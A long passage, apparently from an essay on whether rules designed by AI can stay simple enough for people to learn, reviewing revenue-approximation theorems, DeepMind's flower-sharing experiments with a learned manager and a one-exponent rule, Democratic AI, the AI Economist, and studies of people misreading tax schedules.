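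In *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014), Moshe Babaioff and three co-authors proved that when the values are independent and the buyer is additive, the better of these two rules always earns at least a sixth of what the best menu earns, however many goods there are. Giannakopoulos and Hahn recount that the proven limit on the best menu's advantage later fell from a factor of 6 to 5.2 and then, in 2026, to 3.52, in a proof that an AI system at Google derived autonomously. Huang's *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026) lowered it to 2.645. Giannakopoulos and Hahn lowered it to 2.5, which means the better simple rule earns at least 40 per cent of the optimum. They also constructed goods for which the best menu earns 2.19 times as much as the better simple rule, so no general guarantee can exceed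 about 46 per cent. Huang found that one bundle alone earns at least half the optimum if the distributions are also "regular", which roughly means that each extra sale from lowering a price brings in less than the one before.

A superintelligent seller couldn't beat the factor of 2.5 by searching harder, because the bound already covers every possible menu. It could beat it by knowing more about the buyer. If the council could predict each visitor's values, it would charge each one what the parking and the swim were worth to him and earn £3 on average, instead of £2.25. The theorems compare simple general rules with complex general rules, and neither kind earns as much as prices set for each person. A loss of up to 60 per cent is also large. Few people would accept a simple rule for running hospitals if they were assured only that it would save at least 40 per cent as many lives as the best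 one.

The designer's ability still matters, because good simple rules can be very hard to find. Rubinstein studied sellers who divide their goods into several bundles and put one price on each, so that buyers can decide about each bundle separately. In some cases, the best division earns almost twice as much as either selling every good separately or selling them all in one bundle. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, but Rubinstein gives a fast method that gets as close to the best division's revenue as the seller likes.

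### Goods with related values

The guarantee no longer holds when the buyer's values for the goods may be correlated. Hart and Nisan proved that for any limit on the number of offers in a menu, and any share of the optimum, however small, there are two goods for which every menu within the limit earns less than that share.

The proof has two parts. The easier part shows that a menu with m offers can earn at most m times as much as the best single offer. At least one of the m offers must bring in at least 1/m of the revenue, and it would earn at least as much if the seller removed the others, because everyone who chose it still prefers it to nothing. The harder part constructs pairs of goods for which the best menu earns an arbitrarily large multiple of what the best single offer earns. If that multiple is a million, a menu with ten offers can earn at most 1/100,000 of the optimum. Long menus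 earn more in these cases because they can include separate offers for many types of buyer, so that buyers who would pay a lot don't settle for an offer meant for someone else.

This is consistent with the result that 1/ε⁴ offers come within ε of the best, which also holds for correlated goods. That result limits the loss in money, while this one concerns the share of the optimum. In the bad cases with values between 0 and 1, the optimum is tiny, so a seller can be within a penny of it and still lose nearly all of the optimal revenue.

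The bad cases also require some buyers to value the goods enormously more than others do. If all values lie between a lowest amount L and a highest amount H, Hart and Nisan show that the number of offers needed to get a given share of the optimum grows at most with the square of the logarithm of H/L. It is hard to say which result fits the rules a superintelligence might write for a society. People's income, health and housing are correlated, so the favorable theorem about independent values probably doesn't apply. But the result about the bad cases may not apply either if no one's stake in a rule is a billion times anyone else's.

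### Simplicity as insurance against ignorance

In all these results, the seller knows exactly how often each combination of values occurs. Suppose the council knows only that each good is worth £1 or £2 with equal chance, and doesn't know how the two values are related. If the visitors who value parking at £2 are the same ones who value swimming at £2, the joint ticket at £3 sells only half the time and earns £1.50, while separate sale still earns £2. No menu could earn more in that case, because the pair is in effect a single good worth £2 or £4, for which one fixed price is best. Separate prices therefore guarantee £2 however the values are related, and no menu can guarantee more. Hart and Nisan look for combinations that make the optimum as large as possible, and they mention that the economist Gabriel Carroll has studied the opposite problem, in which the combination is the worst one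 for the seller.

Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) gives a similar argument for a simple way of paying people. An employer knows only some of the things a worker could do, and judges each contract by its worst possible result. If neither side minds risk and the employer can't fine the worker, the best contract is linear, meaning the worker gets a fixed share of whatever he produces. Suppose the share is half, and one method the employer knows about produces £100 at a cost to the worker of £20, which leaves him £30. He will switch to a method the employer doesn't know about only if it leaves him at least £30, so his half of the output, and therefore the employer's half, must be at least £30. A bonus for passing a target doesn't give this protection, because the worker might find a way to pass the target and produce little else.

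This reason for simplicity weakens as the designer learns more. A council that knew the two values were independent would switch to the joint ticket and earn £2.25. If it knew that everyone who valued one good at £2 valued the other at £1, it could charge £3 for the pair and sell to every visitor. A superintelligence that could foresee how people would respond to a complicated rule would have little need for a simple one as insurance. It would still face some uncertainty, especially if its rules had to last for decades or if other AI systems were looking for loopholes. But people shouldn't count on the designer's caution to give them rules they can learn. They may want a simple rule as their own insurance, because they can't check how good the designer's forecasts are, and a simple rule may do only tolerable harm if those forecasts are wrong.

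### Who bears the cost

An average loss can also hide who loses. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study rules that rank people by a prediction, as a college does when it admits the applicants it expects to do best. In their model, a simple rule treats some people alike even though their characteristics differ. They assume that a disadvantaged group has fewer members with the characteristics that predict success, and that once those characteristics are known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction.

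Their two results are easiest to see in a small made-up case. A college has fifty places and a hundred applicants who all passed its exam. Its simple rule uses only the exam result, so it draws lots. Some applicants would score 10 on the course and the rest 4, and a second test would show which. Forty-five of the sixty advantaged applicants would score 10, but only ten of the forty disadvantaged ones would. The lottery admits students with an average score of 7.3, about twenty of them disadvantaged. If the college first admits the ten strong disadvantaged applicants and then draws lots for the other forty places, the average rises to 7.6 and the number of disadvantaged students rises to about twenty-three. This illustrates the first result, that some more complex rule is always both more efficient and more equitable than the simple one.

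The second result is that simple rules create a reason to discriminate. A college that saw only the exam would find that its advantaged applicants average 8.5 and the others 5.5, so it could raise its scores by favouring the advantaged group. A college that also saw the second test would gain nothing from knowing applicants' groups.

The first result doesn't mean that the most efficient rule would be fairer. If the college filled its places with applicants who would score 10, only about nine of the fifty students admitted would be disadvantaged, fewer than half as many as under the lottery. A designer would have to care about equity to pick the complex rule that improves it. Still, the results matter to anyone who values legible rules as a protection for ordinary people, because the people a simple rule misjudges may be those who most need protection.

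### Long menus that are easy to use

Menu size is a poor guide to what people can understand. A shop that sells twenty goods separately has only twenty prices, but its menu size is 1,048,575 because every different basket a customer could buy counts as an offer. Hart and Nisan themselves call the measure "very crude", since a huge menu may have a short description.

*The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2021) shows that a buyer can get what he wants even from the uncountable menu for the Beta(1,2) goods by sending the seller fewer than two binary digits on average. In the simplest case, with a single good, the seller draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the buyer gets the good if his preferred chance of receiving it is larger. He sends that chance one binary digit at a time, and they stop at the first digit where the two numbers differ.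 Each digit has an even chance of differing, so two are enough on average. But the buyer must first work out which of the uncountably many offers suits him best, and the short message doesn't help him do that.

Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2022), in *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited*, propose counting the simple steps a buyer needs to find his best choice, where one step is working out what he would buy if every good had its own price. By this measure, a customer in the shop with a million possible baskets needs one step. This comes closer to measuring what people need from a rule, which is to see easily what they should do. But it still measures how hard it is to choose in the shop, not whether the customer could have planned for the prices before he left home.

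### Rules for the buyer's benefit

The seller in these theorems wants the buyer's money, but a designer who wanted to help people would measure success differently. The joint ticket at £3 earns the council 25p more than charging £1 for each good, but it cuts visitors' average gain from £1 to 25p and leaves a quarter of them with neither good. The best rule for visitors is to give everything away, which is also the simplest rule. Long menus help a seller largely by stopping people who would pay a lot from paying less, and a benevolent designer with plenty to give has no such reason to make a rule complex.

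The problem returns when goods are scarce, because giving away a flat or hospital appointment doesn't settle which of several people gets it. Public services often ration by making people queue or fill in forms, which takes effort and benefits nobody. Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*, study how well simple rules do in such cases, measured by the value people receive minus the burden of getting it. They assume that each person wants one item and that people's values are independent. The designer either sets a required amount of effort for each item or offers each person a free chance at an item of her choice. The better of these rules, or a random mixture of the two, achieves at least about 17 per cent of the best possible total, and at least about 31 per cent if all the values come from the same distribution. As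 with revenue, these guarantees limit the loss from using a simple rule but still allow it to be large.

When several people act strategically, a designer can even do better by taking options away. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, discuss auctions for advertising slots beside search results. If advertisers can bid a different amount for each slot, they can settle into a pattern where each bids on a different slot, nobody competes, and the search engine earns nothing, yet no advertiser would gain by changing its bids alone. Requiring each advertiser to submit a single bid, which the auction scales by each slot's expected number of clicks, rules out that pattern. But this result depends on advertisers knowing how much the slots are worth to one another, and in some of the simplified auctions that Dütting and colleagues examined,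 the search engine could still earn almost nothing.

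## A shared resource managed by a learned rule

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested a complex rule and a simple one on real people, whereas the theorems about price lists assume customers who always pick the offer that suits them best. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained an AI system to manage a shared resource and studied what it did. They then wrote a much simpler rule that imitated it, and had groups of paid volunteers play under one of the two. The simple rule is a small working example of something a commenter on *Free to Optimize* had only imagined, a comprehensible rule that comes out of an incomprehensible process.

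### The field of flowers

Four people play an online game for money. They share a field that starts with 200 flowers, the most it can hold. In each round, a program called the manager decides how many flowers each player gets. Players turn some of their flowers into coins, which they keep, and return the rest. Each returned flower adds 1.4 flowers to the field, but a field that falls to zero can't recover. The players don't know that the game will last 40 rounds, and the researchers pay them only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, so it makes sense to play as if the game could end at any time.

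A sample screen in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly players can deplete a shared field. Each of four players receives 50 flowers. One returns 14, another 28, and the other two nothing. Those 42 flowers grow to 58.8, so the field has lost more than two thirds of its flowers in one round. To keep a full field from shrinking, the players must return about 71 per cent of what they receive, which lets them keep 57 coins a round between them for as long as the game lasts.

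The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often look after shared resources by organising themselves. Koster and colleagues prevented the players from talking, making agreements or punishing one another, to see what a manager could achieve through its offers alone.

They began with hand-written rules that mix two ways of sharing. If R is the number of flowers in the field and w is a number between 0 and 1, then

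offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (her last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

The four players get equal shares when w = 1, and shares proportional to what each returned in the previous round when w = 0. After the round on the sample screen, equal sharing would offer each player 14.7 flowers. Proportional sharing would offer 19.6 to the player who returned 14 and 39.2 to the one who returned 28. The other two would get nothing in that round or any later one, because a player with no flowers has none to return.

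The formula also shows what each rule encourages. Under equal shares, a player who returns one more flower adds 1.4 flowers to the field but gets back only a quarter of that, 0.35, in her next offer. Under an even mix (w = 0.5) she gets back 0.875, which is still a loss. Under proportional shares she gets back the whole 1.4, as long as the field is below its limit. Proportional sharing therefore comes close to giving each player a private field, and a player who returns nothing even once loses hers for good.

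### Experiment 1

The first experiment involved 640 people in 160 groups. Forty groups played under equal shares, forty under the even mix and forty under proportional shares. Equal sharing usually ended in collapse. All four players were still active at the end of only 5 per cent of games under equal shares, compared with 30 per cent under the even mix. Under proportional shares, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end with at least one player, but none lasted with all four. Typically, several players dropped out early, sometimes leaving a single person to tend the field.

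The last forty groups played under the AI manager. To train it, Koster and colleagues had collected 537 games from other volunteers and used them to build simulated players. These neural networks received the same information as a human player (the current offers, the previous returns and the size of the field) and learned to predict how much a person would return. The researchers then trained the manager with reinforcement learning over hundreds of thousands of updates, scoring it by the total coins that four simulated players kept. The score did not reward equality, simplicity or the players' approval.

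Under this manager, human groups kept about 150 per cent more coins than under proportional shares, the most productive of the three hand-written rules. They also shared the coins more equally. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that for four players runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 0.75, was just over 0.2 under the learned manager and just under 0.4 under proportional shares. It was only about 0.1 under the other two rules, but there everyone was about equally poor. Sixty-five per cent of the learned manager's games lasted to the end, and 55 per cent of those still had all four players.

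The field did not last detectably longer under the manager than under proportional shares, but fewer players stayed active under proportional shares. The manager also did not keep detectably more players active than the even mix did, but the field ran down sooner under the even mix.

### Working out what the manager did

The learned manager was a neural network with a memory of the game so far. Each round, it took in nine numbers and set a share for each player and a share to leave in the field. Koster and colleagues couldn't work out its rule by inspecting the network, so they looked for patterns in its behaviour.

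In the first pattern, the manager's offers became more equal as the field filled up. To check that the size of the field was the cause, the researchers gave the manager false figures for it in simulated games. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint that the offers were about as unequal as under proportional shares when the figure was a tenth of the true one, and became more equal when the figure was too high.

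The manager also typically punished a player who returned nothing by offering her no flowers for one to five rounds, and then made her a generous offer. Under proportional shares, the same lapse would have shut her out permanently.

A third pattern was that the learned manager's offers to a player were most closely related to what she returned afterwards, in the same round, whereas proportional offers depend on what she returned in the round before. Koster and colleagues interpret this as coaxing, where generous offers prompt generous returns. That is plausible, though a player with more flowers can return more without feeling more generous.

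### A rule with one exponent

For the simple rule, the researchers kept the first pattern and let the others go. They used the same formula as before but made w depend on the field:

w = (R/200)^k

They tried about a hundred values of k on the simulated players and chose 22, which earned the most coins. An exponent this high keeps w close to zero until the field is nearly full. The table shows the effect for a player who returned nothing in the previous round and for one who made half of all the returns.

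| Flowers in the field | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 75 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 86 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

A lower exponent would share the resource more equally while the field was still small. The simulations suggested that this would fail because excluded players would return to offers too small for them to participate properly. It works better to let the reliable players fill the field first and then readmit everyone with larger offers.

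The formula can temporarily exclude a player who returns nothing, even though it has no explicit rule for punishment. Suppose the field is full and everyone gets 50 flowers. Three players return 71 per cent and the fourth keeps everything. The field falls to 150 and the fourth player's next offer is 0.07 flowers, so she can't return any, because the game only accepts whole flowers. If the other three now return 80 per cent of what they get, the field grows to 168, then to 187, and then fills up, while her offers go from 0.07 to 0.9, 11 and 50. If they go on returning 71 per cent, the field stays at 150 and she stays shut out. Even if she knows the formula perfectly, she can't know how long her exclusion will last, because that depends on how much three strangers return.

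### The simple rule against the learned one

In Experiment 2, forty groups played under each of three rules: proportional shares, the simple rule and the learned manager. Players earned more under the simple rule and the learned manager than under proportional shares. The experiment detected no difference in earnings between the simple rule and the learned manager, but with only forty groups per rule, it could easily have missed a modest one. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either of the others.

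For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues built new simulated players from a total of 990 games, including games played under the first learned manager and the simple rule, and trained a new manager on them. They also doubled the number of groups to eighty per rule. This time players earned more under the learned manager, though the researchers call the difference slight, and players under the simple rule were again more equal. Judging roughly from the test statistics, if someone picked one game at random from each side, the learned manager's players would have earned more in total about 61 per cent of the time, and the simple rule's players would have been more equal about 76 per cent of the time.

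The gap in earnings may not reflect simplicity alone, because the experiment may have included neither the best simple rule nor the best rule overall. The exponent of 22 was the best within one family of formulas for the first set of simulated players, and the researchers didn't tune it again when they retrained the manager. A better designer might have found a more profitable rule of either kind. The experiment does show that a gap too small to detect at first can become detectable once the complex rule improves, but we can't tell from one round of retraining whether the gap would keep growing under a much more capable designer.

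The result also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. They trained the manager only to increase total earnings, so it isn't surprising that it left players less equal. In further simulations they added a penalty for inequality, and as they raised the penalty, the players' earnings became more equal but smaller in total. Given the results of Experiment 3, a designer who cared enough about equality might have preferred the simple rule to the learned manager, and would then have given up nothing by choosing it.

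The players preferred the simple rule, even though groups under the retrained manager took home more money. In a questionnaire, they rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and more encouraging of cooperation, and they were keener to play under it again.

### What the players were told

In Experiments 2 and 3, Koster and colleagues described each manager to its players before the game. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would tend to give some flowers to everyone when there were a lot, however little they had returned, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Players under the learned manager read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. The researchers made this description "intentionally less informative".

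The ratings therefore don't show whether players liked the simple rule because it was simple or because someone had explained it. The researchers could have tested this by leaving the simple rule unexplained for some groups, or by giving others a summary of the three patterns they had found in the learned manager. However, the explanations may not account for the whole difference in ratings. The preprint shows that the learned managers, unlike the simple rule, shut out some players who had just returned a sizeable amount, and those players had good reason to call the manager unfair, whatever they had read beforehand.

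The explanation of the simple rule was also incomplete, because it left out the exponent. A player who sees 150 flowers in a field that holds 200 might reasonably expect something for everyone, but if she returned nothing in the last round, she gets 0.07 of a flower. The explanation's two sentences told players the direction in which the rule shifts as the field fills, but not that the shift comes in the last tenth of the field. Players could therefore learn the rule in outline but predict their own treatment only roughly.

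That problem would be easy to fix. The manager was following the formula, so the researchers could have given an accurate description by printing the formula or a table like the one above. This avoids much of the difficulty Vredenburgh raises about explaining complex procedures. A short description of the learned manager, by contrast, would have been wrong in some rounds, including those in which it shut out people who had just contributed.

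Predicting what a rule does to the whole group is harder. The simulated players closely predicted the human results, even for the simple rule, which was not used in the games they were trained on. Koster and colleagues could therefore estimate how rich and how equal a group would be before any human had played under the rule. The human players had no such forecast. This matters little if the designers only want the players to earn more, but a designer with other aims could have the same advantage and describe its rule just as openly.

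### Practice without an explanation

Forty rounds give players little time to get used to a rule, so in Experiment 4 the researchers had 80 new groups play three games in a row. Half the groups played under the retrained manager, again knowing only its aim. The other half played under proportional shares, with fuller instructions than before, which explained that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer, and that any one player could gain by keeping more.

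The groups under the learned manager earned more in all three games, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under proportional shares fell. A clear explanation of the proportional rule, and even of how to cooperate under it, wasn't enough to make it work well. The learned manager's groups improved with practice although nobody had explained its rule to them, which supports the view that people can learn to live with rules they can't state.

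But rising earnings don't show that players could predict what the manager would offer them. They may have learned only that returning a lot usually earned them more. The manager also followed one fixed policy and showed players the results of each choice within a minute or two, so it was about as easy to learn from as an opaque rule could be. Few pension or tax rules give such quick feedback. No group in Experiment 4 played under the simple rule, so nobody knows whether players would have improved faster under it.

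### How far a game with four players can take the argument

The simple rule did so well partly because a manager in the game can respond only to the size of the field, the offers and the returns. It isn't very surprising that a formula with one exponent captures most of what matters. A rule for allocating hospital treatment could depend on thousands of facts about each patient, and there might be no single quantity like the size of the field that mostly determines what the rule should do. The players were also all from Britain and America, and Koster and colleagues say that success in a stylised game doesn't guarantee that the same principles would work in more natural settings.

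The researchers also simplified the manager's policy by hand. They decided which patterns to look for, which to keep and what kind of formula to try, and they acknowledge that other formulas might have worked. They could do this because the manager was a small network that trained within a day on a single graphics processor, and because they could test their guesses on simulated players as often as they liked. If a superintelligence's policy were too intricate for people to study this way, the superintelligence would have to write the simple rule itself. People could still test the rule, but they would depend on the superintelligence to tell them what they were giving up.

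### Democratic AI

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, arrived at a readable rule in a different way. It used an investment game with four players. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 10 or fewer. The players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a mechanism divides it among them. As in the later study, the researchers trained an AI system on simulated players, but they scored it by how many of those players would vote for its way of dividing the fund.

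Human players then tried two mechanisms and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The learned mechanism won 66 per cent of votes against dividing the fund equally and 61 per cent against dividing it in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed. Against dividing it according to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed, it won 54.5 per cent overall but had no reliable lead when starting incomes were most unequal. It won 63 per cent against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

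This system had no memory and treated every round alike, so Koster and colleagues could draw its whole policy as a surface on a chart. The surface gives the richer player's share of the fund for any combination of her contribution and the others'. The chart shows that the system compensated poorer players for giving a large share of their coins, and the data from the games show that it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs. The researchers had limited what the rule could depend on before training began, so they didn't have to guess at a simpler rule afterwards.

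A similar limit might not have hurt performance much in the flower game. Koster and colleagues also trained a manager without memory, and it did only slightly worse than the one with memory. But its offers still depended on nine numbers, too many to show on one chart.

Players liked the simple rule better, but people don't always favour simpler rules. In the 2022 study, people voted for a learned mechanism over simpler ones that anyone could state in a sentence. The researchers had trained that mechanism to win votes, and players had to learn how each mechanism worked by playing under it, without an explanation. People may favour a rule that treats them well, and like it more when someone explains how it works.

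### A table with forty-six rows

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, made the simplifying step more systematic. All fifty players in their game are simulated. They form a network, and each is at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Players either contribute or don't, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Any player who becomes too poor can no longer contribute. A learned planner decides how to divide every pool.

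The simple rule that people had extracted from a learned policy in the flower game also helped to train this planner. Without any guidance, none of eight training runs reached a cooperation rate above 90 per cent. All eight runs still fell short when the planner began by imitating equal sharing and proportional sharing. When the researchers added a version of the simple rule to the examples, seven of the eight runs passed 90 per cent.

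Oin and colleagues then approximated each of the planner's decisions as a mixture of three simple ones: share equally, share in proportion to contributions, and give everything to the individual at the centre. In their first version, the mixture depends only on which of fourteen levels of wealth the group is at. This worked well when everyone had the same number of neighbours but badly when they didn't. In the second version, the mixture also depends on how many neighbours the individual at the centre has, which makes a table of 46 rows with three weights in each.

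The table did better than the planner it came from when tested on new networks over 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the planner's training games. The planner's results got worse over time on two of the four kinds of network, while the table kept cooperation high on all of them. The planner had probably adapted too closely to the networks it trained on, and averaging its decisions within each row of the table would have removed some of that. If so, simplicity protected against a designer relying too heavily on its training data, much as it protects Carroll's employer against a different risk.

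A table like this is interpretable in the sense common in AI research, which is that an expert can see what the system computes. But it is not a legible rule, because the people living under it could hardly plan with it. For the best-connected individuals, the weight on equal sharing is 20 per cent when the group's average holdings are just below 406.3, drops to 2 per cent between 406.3 and 406.7, and then returns to 20 per cent. No one sharing the pool could guess this, and the table doesn't include a reason for it.

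The principles behind such rules also don't necessarily carry over from one game to the next. In the flower game, the simple rule rewards contributors when the field is low and shares equally when it is full. In the first of the two network rules, the weight on equal sharing is highest, at 40 per cent, when the group is at its poorest, and falls to 1 per cent once the group is somewhat better off. One reason for this is that individuals in the network game who fall too low can never contribute again. But someone who had learned from the flower game to expect strict rules in hard times would have predicted the opposite.

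## Tax schedules designed by machine and misread by people

A tax schedule lists a few income brackets with a rate for each. It is much shorter than the 46-row table for the network game, but experiments show that many people misread even a short schedule. One designed by a machine should be about as easy to learn as the one it replaces, since people have lived under such schedules for generations. The best-known attempt to design one is the AI Economist, built by researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce. It did well with simulated workers who had practised for the equivalent of millions of tax years, far more than the fifty or so that a real person gets.

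### A planner and four workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates a small economy in which four workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers want money and dislike work, and some earn more per house than others. Each game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a neural network called the planner sets the rates for seven brackets taken from the American federal income tax. The same schedule applies to everyone, and the workers share the revenue equally.

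The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, the workers to increase their own benefit and the planner to increase a social score. In the main experiments, that score was total income multiplied by equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient. Training both sides at once is unstable because changes in the tax rates alter what the workers should do, and changes in the workers' behaviour alter which rates are best. The researchers therefore let the workers practise without taxes first, and gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10 to 100 per cent.

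They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best rate on the next pound for someone with income z:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is how much the designer values an extra pound for people earning more than z, compared with an extra pound for the average person. The number a is larger when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's incomes rise when the share they keep of each extra pound rises by 1 per cent. If people respond strongly to taxes, e is large and the best rate is low.

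The planner's schedules scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's. In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported a lead of 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. On a different score, which adds up the workers' wellbeing and gives more weight to lower earners, the leads were 8 and 2 per cent respectively. In a simpler economy, where workers made one decision each and did not affect one another, the planner's rates almost matched those from Saez's formula. The formula is known to be optimal in that economy, so the match is good evidence that the training method works.

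The formula fell behind in the larger economy mainly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, the prices of both fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. A standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was 0.87, but the formula did best when the researchers set the elasticity to 3. With G at 0.4 and a at 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would cut the rate from 31 per cent to 12.

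### A schedule without an explanation

Unlike most tax schedules, the one learned in the 2021 version with four workers neither rose nor fell steadily with income. On average, it taxed income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and had its lowest rates in the brackets on either side. The pattern changed when there were more workers, when the researchers changed the score, or when different workers started near the wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the complexity of these economies made an "intuitive explanation" of the schedules impossible.

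A worker could still memorise seven rates, so the schedule is learnable for as long as it lasts. But she could not predict next year's rates, and she could hardly guess that a tax on the builder would lower the price of her wood.

The simulated workers learned to exploit these schedules. The most skilled ones alternated between years of high and low income, which moved more of their earnings into brackets with low rates and cut their total tax. The planner's schedules still did well because the planner had trained against workers who did this. In effect, it designed taxes for a population in which everyone is skilled at reducing their tax.

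### The trial with people

The 2020 study also tried a learned schedule on American volunteers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played a simplified version of the game for real money under four systems in random order: no taxes, the federal schedule, Saez's formula, and "Camelback", a fixed schedule from the planner, named for its shape. The researchers reduced all the income cutoffs to a third of their original values because people earned less than the simulated workers, but they did no retraining.

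In 51 games with 58 participants, Camelback did about as well as Saez's schedule on equality multiplied by income. Its only statistically significant lead was over no taxes. In a second set of 60 games with 51 participants, it beat all three alternatives on a score that gave more weight to players who ended with less money.

This was a respectable result for a schedule that no human had tested before, but it doesn't show that people could understand it. The screen told players how many more houses they could profitably build that year, so they could respond to the tax correctly without understanding it. Zheng and colleagues added this aid because it made behaviour less erratic. The missing 16 per cent doesn't show that people failed to understand the schedule, either. In simulation, too, Camelback had only matched Saez's schedule, and the human game left out trade, which had given the planner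 part of its advantage.

### Workers made from a language model

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced both the planner and the workers with a language model. They gave each of a hundred simulated workers a short biography and an earning power drawn from American census data, and the model chose how many hours each would work. The planner proposed changes to the tax rates in writing, then proposed further changes based on how welfare responded.

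In the paper's test with all seven federal brackets, a schedule in the style of Saez raised measured welfare by 114 per cent over the actual American rates, while the planner's schedule raised it by 93 per cent, although the abstract claims an improvement on Saez's approach. The Saez-style schedule came from making small changes to the planner's, so it was hardly independent. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to think that a language model designs better taxes than a good formula plus some trial and error.

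A more useful finding is that the planner did better when tax rates changed less often. It reached 62 per cent of the best attainable welfare when a tax year lasted 8 steps and 90 per cent when it lasted 128, with no further gain from longer years. It had 39 tax years to experiment with in the short version and 47 in the long one, so a lack of attempts probably doesn't explain the gap. Karten and colleagues attribute the gap to workers having too little time to adapt before the rates changed again. Fuller wanted laws to stay constant for the sake of the people who live under them, but here keeping rates constant for longer also helped a planner designed only to maximise its score.

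Karten and colleagues call some of their simulated workers "bounded", a term economists use for people who reason imperfectly. These workers lose wellbeing when taxes conflict with their opinions, but they don't misread the taxes. In a sample of the model's reasoning, an entrepreneur correctly works out that she is in the 32 per cent bracket and keeps 68 cents of her next dollar. The study involved no human workers, so it doesn't show whether people would get this right.

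*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the AI Economist's lead over other tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and on people not responding in ways that the simulation leaves out. Misreading the schedule is one of those ways.

### Two rules or twenty-two

Abeler and Jäger (2015), in *Complex Tax Incentives*, measured how tax complexity alone affects people's choices. They paid 277 people at the University of Nottingham to drag sliders to the middle of a computer screen. Participants earned a fixed amount per slider, paid taxes that rose with the number they completed, and had to decide in advance how many to do. The taxes followed two rules for 80 participants and 22 rules for the other 197, and some of the 22 applied only to part of the range. Both groups would earn the most by completing 58 sliders, with the same maximum earnings and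 the same loss for missing that number slightly.

With two rules, 34 per cent of people chose exactly 58, but with 22 rules only 1.7 per cent did. Over the whole experiment, people in the complex version earned 23 per cent less. They also spent longer on their first decision, a harm that a designer who looked only at earnings would miss. Abeler and Jäger value the extra time at £1.16 per person, compared with the £1.51 that people lost by choosing worse.

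The researchers then added a new tax or subsidy, and later a second one, each described in the same words to both groups. The typical participant in the simple version changed her output by 17 sliders, the right amount for someone who had started at the best number. In the complex version, the typical change was 12, about 30 per cent less. Participants in that version didn't change their choice at all 9 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent in the simple version, and they were no less likely to ignore a large tax than a small one. A clear new rule therefore has less effect when it joins a body of rules that people can't follow, so a designer who makes each rule easy to read may still end up with a system in which none of them works properly.

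The experiment shows complexity at its worst in one respect, because the 22 rules achieved nothing that the two rules didn't. Participants also had only ten minutes to study the rules and got no feedback until the end. But experience doesn't solve the problem. Abeler and Jäger cite an official estimate that at least 2.2 million American taxpayers overpaid because they didn't itemise their deductions.

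### Mistaking the average rate for the marginal rate

Many people seem to mistake their average tax rate for their marginal rate, a subtler error about tax brackets than the one made by the confused reader of *Free to Optimize*. The marginal rate is the tax rate on the next pound earned, and the average rate is total tax divided by total income. When rates rise with income, the marginal rate is higher, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to earn more. Payslips show total pay and total tax, which makes the average rate much easier to find.

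In *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) asked 4,197 American taxpayers to estimate the federal income tax of an imaginary person much like themselves at a series of different incomes, and paid them for accuracy. The guesses were too high for lower incomes and too low for higher ones, and they varied with the respondent's own income, as would happen if people applied their own average tax rate to every income. The researchers estimate that 43 per cent of people did this, which economists call "ironing" because it flattens the schedule into a straight line. As a result, people on average thought that tax rose within their own bracket at only about 81 per cent of the true rate.

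People may not act as they say they would in a survey, so Rees-Jones and Taubinsky also ran an experiment with 3,130 participants. Each chose between adding money to a taxed account and adding a smaller sum to an untaxed one, under one of 54 randomly assigned tax schedules. Only 9 per cent responded to the marginal rate, which was the correct one to use. Another 35 per cent responded to the average rate, and the rest responded to neither. Participants could bring up the full tax table with one click, and 46 per cent did.

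Half of the schedules had two brackets and half had five. Most people used the wrong number even with two brackets, and the researchers found no evidence that they made this mistake less often than with five. Making rules short may not be enough to make them easy to understand.

### What a misreading does to the best schedule

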